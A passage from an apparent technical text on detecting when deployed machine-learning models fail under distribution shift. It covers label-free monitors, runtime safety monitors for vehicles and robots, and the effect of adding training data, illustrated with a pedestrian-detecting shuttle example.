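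Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on other states and on years up to 2018. The monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, although just 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the shifts the monitor missed may have been too small to matter.

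### Disagreement among models that fit equally well

Disagreement is another possible sign of error. Many different models can fit the same training data. If the shuttle's recordings do not settle whether a certain blurred shape is a person, some of these models will report a person and others won't. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a monitor called D3M:

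1. Train the model with a final layer that produces a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output.
2. Take a batch of cases that resemble the training data but were not part of it. Draw many alternative sets of predictions from the distribution, and record the highest share of cases on which any set differs from the model's main prediction.
3. Repeat this with other batches to find the normal range.
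4. In service, calculate the same number for a batch of new cases and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the normal values.

The monitor needs neither labels nor the training data once it is in service, which helps hospitals that may not keep copying patient records.

The theory assumes that the rule connecting inputs to correct answers has not changed and that the alternative models disagree more on the new cases than on familiar ones. If they disagree just as much on familiar cases, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate however many cases the monitor collects. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues recommend a more accurate main model to make this less likely. The alternatives can also share mistakes. If they all rely on the white stripes of a zebra crossing to detect people, they will all miss the same person between parked cars, and their agreement will look reassuring. In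 D3M the alternatives differ only in the final layer, so they have a lot in common.

The table shows how often D3M detected three harmful shifts, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Harmful shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

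Results for the heart records varied widely between runs. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and further training during deployment.

To test a benign shift, the researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it over later half-year periods. Its performance barely changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while other methods raised them more often. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients from other age groups, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change.

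### Training a model to contradict itself

Prior-fitted networks (PFNs), a newer kind of model, need a different approach. A PFN takes a table of labelled examples as part of its input and predicts the answers for new rows without retraining. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes CALD, a monitor for these models. CALD needs a small set of familiar cases with known answers, called anchors, and a batch of new cases without labels.

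CALD retrains the last part of the network for 50 steps to keep its predictions on the anchors correct while reversing its predictions on the new cases. If the new cases resemble the anchors, these aims conflict, because a change that reverses the predictions on the new cases also makes those on the anchors worse. The conflict is weaker when the new cases are very different, so the network can fit the anchors better. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error on the anchors is unusually low. It finds the normal range for this error by repeating the procedure on familiar batches, and starts from the original network each time.

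The false-alarm guarantee assumes that an ordinary batch in service comes from the same input distribution as the familiar batches, so it does not cover benign shifts. The proof that CALD detects harmful shifts applies only when the new cases are extremely different, a condition that did not hold in any of the ten data sets where the researchers checked it. Pure label shift and concept shift are outside the method's scope.

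The tests of CALD used two PFNs, TabICL and TabPFN, on seven harmful and seven benign shifts. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table gives averages calculated from the results, with each monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar data.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
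| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Low model confidence | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, which uses the model's gradients | 76% | 36% |
| D-MMD, which compares input distributions | 94% | 83% |

CALD with TabICL has the best balance, but its lead over plain confidence is small. It also raised an alarm every time on two of the benign shifts, including one where accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. The figures may overstate CALD's performance because the researchers chose its learning rate partly with data from the known shifts, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

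A formula in the paper explains the false alarms. If *r* is how many times as common a case has become, and ℓ is 1 when the model gets that case wrong and 0 when it gets it right, the increase in the error rate is the average of

(*r* − 1) · ℓ

over the original cases. A case that the model gets right adds nothing, however common it becomes. CALD reacts to changes in all the cases, including those, so it can raise an alarm when the model is making no more mistakes than before.

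### Choosing which cases people check

None of these label-free monitors is reliable enough to replace labels, but they can help staff decide which recordings to check first. Suppose the shuttle's staff have time to check 1,000 of the 10,000 encounters in a winter month, and an automatic judge marks 100 encounters as likely misses. The staff check those 100 and find 40 real misses. If they stopped there, they would report a miss rate of 0.40%, within the 0.5% limit. But the other 9,900 encounters contain 21 more misses, so the true rate is 0.61%.

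They should spend the remaining time on 900 encounters chosen at random from the 9,900. Each of these represents 11 encounters, so each miss among them counts as 11. If the staff find two, the estimate is

(40 + 2 × 11) / 10,000 = 0.62%

The standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.23 for 1,000 encounters chosen at random from the whole month.

Staff can favour encounters in low sun or any other condition in the same way, provided that every encounter has a known, nonzero chance of selection and they weight each miss by one divided by that chance. Zhang and colleagues cite "active" and "stratified" versions of the combined estimator for such samples, but their own version requires a simple random sample. If staff checked only the worst-looking recordings and used that version unchanged, the correction for the judge's bias would be wrong.

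The shuttle should also save recordings from random stretches of driving, whether or not the camera detected anyone, because a person the camera missed leaves no entry in its log. A tired reviewer may also miss someone in a dark coat whom the camera missed. Having a second person check some of the recordings, including ones where the first reviewer found nothing, gives an idea of how often reviewers miss people.

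### How label delay adds to detection delay

Late labels delay an alarm by as long as they take to arrive, but having only a few labels can delay it much longer. With every encounter labelled, the betting test from the previous section typically needs about 27,000 pedestrians, or just under three months, to detect a risk of 0.61%. A six-week wait for labels adds six weeks to that. If the staff label only 1,000 random encounters a month, the same test takes about 27 months, even when the labels arrive immediately. Choosing the sample with the judge's help, as above, could reduce this to roughly ten months.

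Labels that arrive early can also mislead. For the hospital model, staff can record a death on the day it happens, but they can't record a survival until day 14. On day five, the only known outcomes are deaths, so an error rate calculated then would leave out every patient who survived. The hospital can avoid this by grouping patients by prediction date and scoring each group once all its outcomes are known.

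Partial outcomes can provide an earlier signal. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proposes this approach for share rankings. The hospital could compare deaths in the first five days with the number it would expect by then. This is weaker evidence than the full result, because fewer patients have died by then, but it comes nine days sooner.

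## Raising the alarm early enough to act

The detectors described so far need weeks or months of data. They can show an operator that the shuttle should leave service, but they are too slow to prevent a particular collision. Some requirements, such as staying at least 0.3 metres from people, have to hold at every moment. An alarm raised only when such a requirement is violated comes too late, because a moving machine needs time and distance to stop.

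### The time budget

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² stops in 15/6 = 2.5 seconds and covers 15²/(2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres. If it takes half a second to detect the danger and apply the brakes, it covers another 7.5 metres at full speed, so it needs about 26 metres in all.

At an unchanged speed, the car would cover those 26 metres in 1.75 seconds. The monitor therefore has to start from a *predicted* violation at least that far ahead. For a stationary obstacle, the minimum is

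*t* + *v*/(2*a*)

where *t* is the time for detection, *v* the speed and *a* the braking rate. If the process starts half a second later than this, the car hits the obstacle at 34 km/h.

| | Car | Shuttle | Shuttle with standing passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 m/s | 8.3 m/s | 8.3 m/s |
| Braking rate | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Distance during detection (0.5 s) | 7.5 m | 4.2 m | 4.2 m |
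| Braking distance | 18.8 m | 5.8 m | 17.4 m |
| Prediction needed | 1.75 s | 1.2 s | 2.6 s |

At ten images a second, a monitor that waits for three more images before raising an alarm uses 0.3 seconds of the half second available. *RoboMonitor* (2026), a monitor for robot arms, takes 180 to 200 milliseconds per check, in which time the car would travel about 3 metres. The methods that *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared itself with could not keep up with a moving robot, so it had to test them on recordings.

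Engineers also have to plan for the slowest response, not the average one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, requires detection and response to finish before the hazard becomes unrecoverable. If a monitor usually takes 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes 0.8, the car needs 9 metres more distance than the usual time suggests.

### Predicting the margin

Lin and colleagues built a monitor that predicts the robustness value, the smallest margin by which a system keeps its requirement. At each time step it works as follows:

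1. A neural network takes the vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor calculates the predicted margin ρ̂, which is the smallest distance to any obstacle on the predicted path minus the required distance.
3. It raises an alarm if ρ̂ is smaller than *C*, an allowance for prediction error.
4. Once the five steps have passed, it calculates the true margin ρ and records the error ρ̂ − ρ. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
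5. It uses the recorded errors to adjust *C*.

Suppose the predicted margin is 0.8 metres. The monitor raises no alarm with an allowance of 0.5 metres, but it does with an allowance of 0.9 metres, even though the predicted path clears every obstacle.

The allowance comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound future ones. The standard version fixes *C* before release, for example at a value that 90% of the recorded errors did not exceed. This works only if later errors resemble the recorded ones. In one of the experiments below, a fixed allowance covered 92% of errors under the original conditions but only 72% when the researchers added strong sensor noise.

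Adaptive conformal prediction keeps recording errors in service and also changes the share of them that *C* may leave uncovered. This share, δₜ, follows the rule

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − *e*ₜ)

where δ is the target share and γ is the learning rate. The value of *e*ₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the allowance (an overrun) and 0 if it was not. Lin and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and γ to 0.005. An overrun then lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which enlarges the allowance, and a step without one raises δₜ by 0.0005. Nine good steps cancel one overrun.

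A larger allowance catches more violations but causes more false alarms. To limit the false alarms, the researchers also saved the situations with large errors and trained extra predictors on them. The monitor then uses whichever predictor best matches the current motion.

They tested the monitor on two simulated cars. The first, a small F1Tenth racing car, used 21 laser rays to steer along a corridor 1.5 metres wide with four right-angle turns, and had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. They removed up to five rays or added noise. The second car drove on a two-lane track and had to stay at least 5.4 metres from other vehicles. Its controller had trained with one other vehicle and was tested with up to five. The table gives results for the most severe version of each change. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, precision is the share of its alarms that were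 correct, and timeliness is how many steps before the violation the alarm came, with a maximum of five.

| | Five rays missing | Strong noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | | | |
| No allowance | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive allowance | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive allowance, extra predictors | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Precision** | | | |
| No allowance | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
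| Adaptive allowance | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive allowance, extra predictors | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| **Timeliness (steps)** | | | |
| No allowance | 2.91 | 4.02 | 4.16 |
| Adaptive allowance | 3.11 | 4.80 | 4.88 |
| Adaptive allowance, extra predictors | 4.75 | 4.89 | 4.93 |

The full method predicted at least 94% of violations in all three settings, but 21 to 41% of its alarms were false. With five rays missing, nearly all the improvement in recall came from the extra predictors. These predictors need examples of the new conditions, so when a shift first appears, a monitor would do no better than the middle rows.

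The timeliness figures look excellent because the scale stops at five steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, five steps cover only half a second, but the car in the time budget needs 1.75 seconds. That car's monitor would have to predict 18 steps ahead, and errors usually grow the further ahead it predicts. The experiments also did not connect the alarm to a brake, so they measured whether the monitor predicted violations, not whether the alarm helped avoid them.

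### What the long-run guarantee allows

Adaptive conformal prediction comes with a guarantee that holds under any distribution shift. A 2021 theorem by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès limits how far the average rate of overruns after *T* steps can lie from the target δ. The difference is at most

(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (*T*γ)

where δ₁ is the starting value of δₜ. With the settings above, this is 0.905/5 ≈ 0.18 after 1,000 steps, so the bound still allows an overrun rate of about 0.28, almost three times the target.

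This formula limits deviations in both directions. Lin and colleagues also give a tighter limit for the dangerous direction, (δ + γ)/(*T*γ), which lowers the permitted rate after 1,000 steps to about 0.12. But their longest corridor runs lasted only 200 steps, at which point the tighter limit allows a rate of about 0.2 and the two-sided limit allows any rate.

The guarantee applies to an average, so the overruns can all come together. Starting from δ₁ = 0.1, there can be 23 in a row before the allowance becomes unlimited. At ten steps a second, that takes 2.3 seconds, longer than the 1.75 seconds the car has. After 200 steps without an overrun, δₜ has risen to 0.2 and the possible run increases to 45.

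The errors in the experiments clustered. The original predictor for the corridor was inaccurate at the corners, where the car is most likely to hit a wall. With five rays missing, the adaptive monitor kept its overrun rate within the theoretical limits but predicted only 56% of the violations.

In an overrun, the true margin is smaller than predicted but may still be ample, so an overrun is not the same as a missed collision. The paper also shows that if the monitor never raises an alarm, the vehicle keeps its required distance with an average probability of at least 90%, minus a term that shrinks over time. That is a very weak assurance for a shuttle among pedestrians.

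With the target δ lowered to 0.005, the tighter limit permits an overrun rate of at most 0.7% after 1,000 steps. But two early overruns would then make the allowance unlimited for about 200 steps, and the alarm would stay on for those 20 seconds.

The allowance cannot correct for errors in the positions given to the monitor, which Lin and colleagues assume are exact. If the shuttle's monitor took these positions from the camera and the camera missed a pedestrian, both the predicted margin and the "true" margin calculated afterwards would omit that pedestrian. The recorded error would then be close to zero, so the allowance would not grow.

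### Keeping a safe plan within reach

Engineers can also gain time by restricting how a machine moves, so that it can still reach safety after its perception has failed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) develops this idea for machines that rely on a camera and a neural network. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again.

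The method needs a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network. These states might include a drone on the ground in a field or an aircraft stopped on a taxiway. At every step the controller makes two plans. One continues the task, and the other reaches the recovery set using only measurements that remain reliable when the network fails. Both plans start with the same action, so if the monitor detects a fault at the next step, the second plan is still available.

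The researchers simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land, until it had a plan that would take it safely to the far side. A drone that looked for a landing place only after its vision failed came down in the unsafe area. The shuttle could follow the same principle by always driving slowly enough to stop within the stretch that its radar shows to be clear.

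This works only if the network's errors stay within set limits until the alarm. The alarm therefore has to come no later than the first perception fault (an error outside those limits). To calibrate the alarm, Sinha and colleagues record runs in the new conditions with a supervisor that knows the true position. For each run with a fault, they keep the monitor's anomaly score at the first fault. They set the alarm threshold so that only a small share δ of these scores fall below it. Using one score per run avoids treating successive images, which are closely related, as independent evidence.

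If a fault occurs, the probability that the alarm has not sounded by then is at most

δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + TV

where *n* is the number of recorded faults. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the calibration and service conditions give to the same event. With δ = 4%, 99 recorded faults and no shift, the bound is 5%. To guarantee 0.5%, the makers would need at least 200 recorded faults.

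The main test used a flight simulator in which an aircraft taxied down a runway and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. Its network had been trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and was tested in rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The rate of late alarms stayed within the bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms on perception faults for tolerances down to 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

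More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed. The others stopped needlessly, because a perception fault does not always lead to a violation. The framework also had no way to resume normal operation after a stop.

The guarantee weakens when conditions in service differ from those in the calibration runs. They did not differ in the runway test, because both sets of runs drew their weather from the same distribution. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound the TV term tightly without further assumptions. Suppose half of the shuttle's recorded faults came from rain and half from low sun, but low sun causes 80% of them in winter. That change alone can raise the bound by as much as 30 percentage points, from 5% to 35%. The true rate may be much lower, but the proof no longer rules out 35%. The method therefore covers only shifts that the makers had already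 anticipated and recorded.

Later work has tried to reduce needless stops. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines two monitors. A small, fast one checks for anomalies 20 times a second. When it detects one, a slower language model assesses whether the anomaly matters, while the controller keeps several recovery plans available for as long as that assessment could take. If the anomaly is harmless, the robot continues.

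Choosing a safe place to go also takes time. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model looks for possible landing or stopping places during normal operation and stores their coordinates, so when the alarm comes, the robot only has to plan a path. The system also compares descriptions of the surroundings with types of danger listed in advance, but its accuracy at this depended heavily on the text model. On data from a walking robot, balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe descriptions) ranged from 66 to 90% across text models.

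In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that estimates whether a walking robot could regain its balance within three seconds if it switched immediately to its fallback, a balancing controller. The monitor treats unfamiliar states as unrecoverable. In simulations with the strongest pushes, it predicted failure with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. The researchers note that the estimates are uncalibrated, so they do not provide a guarantee like the one for the runway.

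### Warning signs inside a robot model

All these monitors need positions, a model of the machine's motion or a known fallback. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, instead looked for warnings inside OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 100 times on five simulated tasks, then repeated the runs with a black rectangle over part of the image. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

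They recorded the model's internal values at each step and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the last steps before a failure. On the failed runs with the rectangle, the best probe had an AUC of 0.972, so it nearly always gave a step just before a failure a higher score than an earlier step. A comparison method, which measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, had an AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

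The probe would still make a poor alarm. Its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.35, because very few steps come just before a failure. For example, if 2% of steps do, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only 27% of its flags are correct. On runs with unaltered images, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of those runs failed, but each could fail only once, so most of the warnings were false or repeated.

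The probe also transferred poorly. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUC fell to 0.689. A change in colour caused no failures in 100 runs, so those runs could not test the probe. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) found a similar weakness in probes that identify the type of failure. On a real robot, one version was right 54% of the time on familiar tasks but 22% on new ones, where guessing would give 20%.

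Mahato and Ren acknowledge several limits to their study. The probe's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the results do not demonstrate prediction on independent runs. Simple rules set the failure times, which nobody checked by hand. Some failures were timeouts, which may come long after the robot could have recovered. The study also does not establish that the internal values contain anything a monitor could not get from the images, and it did not test a fallback that could rescue the task.

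Even a long lead time can be misleading, because a monitor that raises alarms often enough will always have raised one early. In exploratory runs with the rectangle, the best probe's warnings came 182 steps before the failure, although the researchers had trained it to recognise only the last 20 steps. But it gave about ten warnings per run.

### The cost of early alarms

The earlier an alarm has to come, the less certain the danger is, and the more often the machine will stop needlessly. Of the 10,000 pedestrians the shuttle fleet meets each month, 20 are on a collision course. If a monitor predicts all 20 collisions and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other pedestrians, the fleet makes about 100 needless stops a month. If predicting further ahead raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the fleet makes about 500 needless stops a month, and only 4% of the alarms are correct.

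Feng and colleagues measured this drawback on their simulated humanoid. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a fall and the share in which the monitor switched to the balancing controller.

| | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walking controller, no pushes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal walking controller, strongest pushes | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
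| Degraded walking controller, no pushes | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |

With the strongest pushes, the monitor predicted every fall, but the balancing controller could not prevent most of them. At least two in five of the monitor's switches came in runs where the robot would probably have stayed upright. With the degraded controller, the monitor prevented more than two thirds of the falls by interrupting almost every run. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting fallback frequency alongside the collision rate.

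A needless stop can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. On the shuttle, hard braking could throw a standing passenger to the floor. *RESCUE* (2026) recommends judging a monitor together with the action it triggers, since good predictions alone do not show that the action helps. RoboMonitor was tested this way on a real packing robot. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. It raised no false alarms in 40 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

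An early alarm is less disruptive if the car first slows down instead of stopping. Slowing from 15 to 10 m/s while the danger is still uncertain cuts the distance the car needs for detection and braking from 26 to 13 metres. The monitor can then wait for more images before it triggers a full stop.

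## Whether more training data fixes the problem

When the shuttle's staff find that the camera misses too many people in low sun, the obvious response is to record more streets and retrain the network. This often helps, but the effect depends on whether they add a larger sample of the same streets, recordings from another city, or a few afternoons of driving towards the sun.

### Three kinds of added data

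A model can fail on a case because its training data contained too few similar ones, and that error shrinks as developers collect more. A model can also fail because its training data differ from the cases in service in a way that more data from the same source would not fix. For example, the data may lack a season or come from an older camera lens.

| Added data | Error from too few examples | Error from mismatch |
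|---|---|---|
| More of the same mix | Falls in every condition already covered | Remains, because missing conditions are still missing |
| Data from new sources | Falls if the new cases resemble those in service | Can shrink or grow, since each source has its own peculiarities |
| Data aimed at the failing condition | Falls in that condition | Shrinks if the makers have identified the condition correctly |

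It is hard to identify which condition the training data lacks. If the makers filmed low sun only at zebra crossings, another 10,000 images from those crossings would contain the same white stripes, and the camera would still miss people who cross between parked cars in low sun.

None of these additions helps if the correct answer has changed and the added data still reflect the old one. Suppose 20% of the people waiting at a kerb used to step into the road, and 60% do so now that the city has removed the pedestrian light. A model trained on 100,000 old cases and 5,000 new ones would estimate the chance at about 22% if it could not tell old cases from new. Adding another 100,000 old cases would lower the estimate to 21%, slightly further from the true 60%. Only cases recorded after the change reflect the new answer, and developers may have to remove the old ones.

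### The low-sun calculation

Suppose the makers trained the camera on 100,000 images in the original mix, so 80,000 show clear days, 15,000 rain and 5,000 low sun. Assume the miss rate in each condition is proportional to the number of images of that condition raised to the power −0.3. Doubling the images of a condition then multiplies its miss rate by 2⁻⁰·³ ≈ 0.81, and tripling them multiplies it by 3⁻⁰·³ ≈ 0.72.

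With the winter mix, the risk is 0.61% against a limit of 0.5%. Doubling everything takes another 100,000 images and gives

0.61% × 0.812 ≈ 0.495%

Adding only 10,000 low-sun images triples that group and lowers its miss rate from 3% to about 2.16%. The risk becomes

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.4% + 0.15 × 2.16% ≈ 0.484%

The targeted addition does slightly better with a tenth of the images. Doubling everything does better on the original mix (0.236% against 0.248%) because low sun is rarer there. A team that compared the two retrained cameras on its old test set would therefore pick the one that does worse in winter.

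The calculation simplifies a model from 2021. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, described the error on a group *g* as

σ² · *n*_g⁻ᵖ + τ² · *n*⁻ᑫ + δ

where *n*_g is the number of training cases from that group and *n* the number from all groups. The second term allows the group to benefit from everyone else's data. The last, δ, is a floor that remains however much data the developers collect. The shuttle calculation keeps only the first term.

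Rolf and colleagues also derived the mix that minimises the overall error for a fixed number of cases. If the groups are equally hard to learn, this mix gives small groups a larger share than they have in the population. For the shuttle in winter, their formula assigns about 55% of the images to low sun and splits the rest almost evenly. The same total of 100,000 images would give a risk of about 0.40%, although the miss rate on clear days would rise from 0.10% to 0.15%.

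All these figures depend on the exponent. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to two image collections, the exponents for a group's own data ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. The shuttle's winter risk would vary as follows:

| Exponent | Double everything | Add 10,000 low-sun images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.569% | 0.563% |
| 0.3 | 0.495% | 0.484% |
| 0.5 | 0.431% | 0.420% |

At 0.1, neither addition brings the camera within its limit.

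A floor can matter even more. Suppose glare hides some people so completely that the camera would miss 2% of pedestrians in low sun however much it was trained. More images could then reduce only the remaining percentage point, and the makers would need about 410,000 low-sun images, not 15,000, to reach an overall miss rate of 0.5%. With a floor of 2.3%, they could never reach it by adding low-sun images alone. One of the 2021 fits, for predicting from census records whether men earned more than $50,000, estimated the floor at a 16% error rate. The paper warns against relying on individual estimates, because quite different values can fit the same data.

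### Where larger collections have helped

The clearest evidence for enlarging the training set comes from document search. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to match queries with relevant passages, using random samples of 30,000 to 480,000 query–passage pairs from an English web search collection. The larger samples therefore added more of the same mix of data. They then tested the model, without further training, on a benchmark of 18 data sets covering nine kinds of search task.

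The error on these unfamiliar data fell smoothly as a power of the number of training pairs, and it was more sensitive to extra data than the error on familiar queries. A second experiment, with Chinese training data and five test collections from fields such as medicine and online shopping, gave a similar result. The pattern held when software wrote the training queries, although human-labelled pairs worked best.

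This is good evidence that more training data of the same kind can help with unfamiliar cases. The close fit is weaker support than it seems, because a curve with three adjustable numbers will pass near almost any five points that fall steadily. The result is also an average across 18 data sets, so error on some of them may hardly have changed. Liu and colleagues estimated that a 10% improvement on both familiar and difficult data, starting from a leading model of the time, would take ten times the training data and a model 25 times as large.

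*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) studied models that predict from tables of records, using eight tasks that included predicting flight delays, bank fraud and meal cooking times. For each task, the researchers enlarged the training set from 10,000 rows to up to about ten million while keeping the test set fixed. Seven of the test sets came from a later period than the training data and the eighth came from different search queries, so the shifts were natural.

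More training data improved results on shifted data for most tasks, often up to the largest size. Results on one task, a financial forecast, levelled off at around a million rows. The improvements were steady but could be small. For cooking times, 900 times as many rows reduced the typical error of XGBoost, a standard method, by 2.5%. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.006 to 0.34, so the shuttle's 0.3 is near the optimistic end, though error on a table of deliveries may not fall with more data in the same way as error on street images.

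*TuringViT* (2026) reports that an image model's results kept improving as its training set grew from 20 million to 850 million captioned images, with the largest gains on two collections of photographs chosen to be hard to recognise. Each model went through its data ten times, so the model with the largest set also received about 42 times as much training as the one with the smallest, which may account for some of the improvement.

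Training on images from more environments can help too. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), a robot working from a changed camera angle succeeded in 27% of attempts after training with images from 100 environments, and in 43% with 10,000 environments. Even with 10,000, it still failed more than half the time.

What the training data contain can matter as much as the amount. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained networks to steer a simulated car and tested them in conditions they had not met. They report that the success rate rose by 11.8 percentage points when the number of recorded drives went from 5 to 14, but the 5 drives came from spring and the 14 from summer. Between 5 and 14 summer drives, the gain was only 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A single autumn drive gave 51.5%, better than the five spring drives.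 These comparisons between seasons are rough because each network's test conditions depended on its training data.

In another of their experiments, a network trained on rural roads by day succeeded in 60.6% of daytime city tests. After the researchers added rural drives at night, the figure rose to 70.1%, although none of the new drives were in a city. With 100 test drives per condition, part of that rise could be due to chance. Success on the original rural roads fell from 100% to 98.3%.

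### Better on familiar cases, worse on shifted ones

Rubachev and colleagues also found conditions under which adding training data makes a model perform worse. Developers keep some cases out of training as validation data, which they use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. The researchers ran the same experiments once with validation data from the same period as the training data and once with validation data from a later period, closer to the test.

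The choice of validation data made little difference with small training sets but began to matter at about a million rows. When the validation data came from the familiar period, adding rows kept improving results for that period but worsened them for the later period on several tasks. The effect was clearest for neural networks that predicted weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, mostly showed smaller gains or a mild decline. With later validation data, results for the later period generally improved or held steady as the training set grew.

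Network size is part of the explanation. The researchers trained 95,700 networks of different widths and settings. Larger networks did better on familiar cases, and their advantage grew with the amount of data, but on later cases a network with about 100,000 parameters was usually as good as any. Validating on familiar data therefore favours large networks that fit the old period very closely, including patterns that do not last.

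The researchers then made the shifts stronger by restricting where the training rows came from. The weather model, for example, was trained only on data from late spring and tested on July. Adding rows from the same few weeks could not supply the missing seasons. The researchers also gave two kinds of model between 5,000 and 40,000 cases that resembled the test. TabPFN, one of the prior-fitted networks used to test CALD, improved when it received these cases along with the rest, but its results on shifted data still declined as more familiar rows were added. An ordinary network, which used the cases only as validation data, was generally more stable and gained little from having 40,000 of them instead of 5,000.

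The shuttle's makers should keep some winter recordings out of training and use them to choose between retrained versions of the camera system. They need other winter recordings for the final test, because the chosen version will tend to score a little better on the recordings used to choose it than on new ones.

### Adding other hospitals

Medical researchers had run into this problem earlier, because a hospital that runs out of its own records usually turns to another hospital's. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using records from 12 American hospitals. Each hospital supplied 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases.

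The effect of adding a hospital depended on the pair. Records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. For hospital 199, the researchers compared several additions:

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

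The study measured how similar two hospitals were by training a simple classifier to tell their records apart, which was harder for more similar hospitals. This measure correlated only weakly (−0.30) with the change in AUC when a model moved between hospitals, but differences in the patients' age, race and sex did not significantly predict that change.

The differences in the table are small, and in most of the hospitals only 5 to 10% of patients died, so each test set contained few deaths. The table is also for a simple statistical model, whereas a neural network tested at hospital 443 improved slightly even when data from the three least similar hospitals was added. Overall performance can also improve while accuracy falls for some patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC at hospital 199, but accuracy for its worst-served group of patients fell from 75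 to 50%, which the researchers attributed to small numbers.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, had already shown one way that adding training data from a second hospital can make a model worse. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with at least 100,000 images, and nine diagnostic labels. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on images from both collections. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease from each source, and compared the networks on the lowest of these four accuracies.

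Adding the second collection lowered that worst accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though the added images came from the same source as half of the test data. When the researchers held the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%, so the larger number of images had been offsetting some of the damage.

The cause was the shortcut that Zech and colleagues had studied, in which a network guesses the diagnosis from the source of the image. Here, combining two collections created the spurious correlation, which neither contained by itself. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. For two pairs of collections, a network could tell almost perfectly which of the two an image came from, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the shortcut classifies correctly and fell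 for those it misclassifies.

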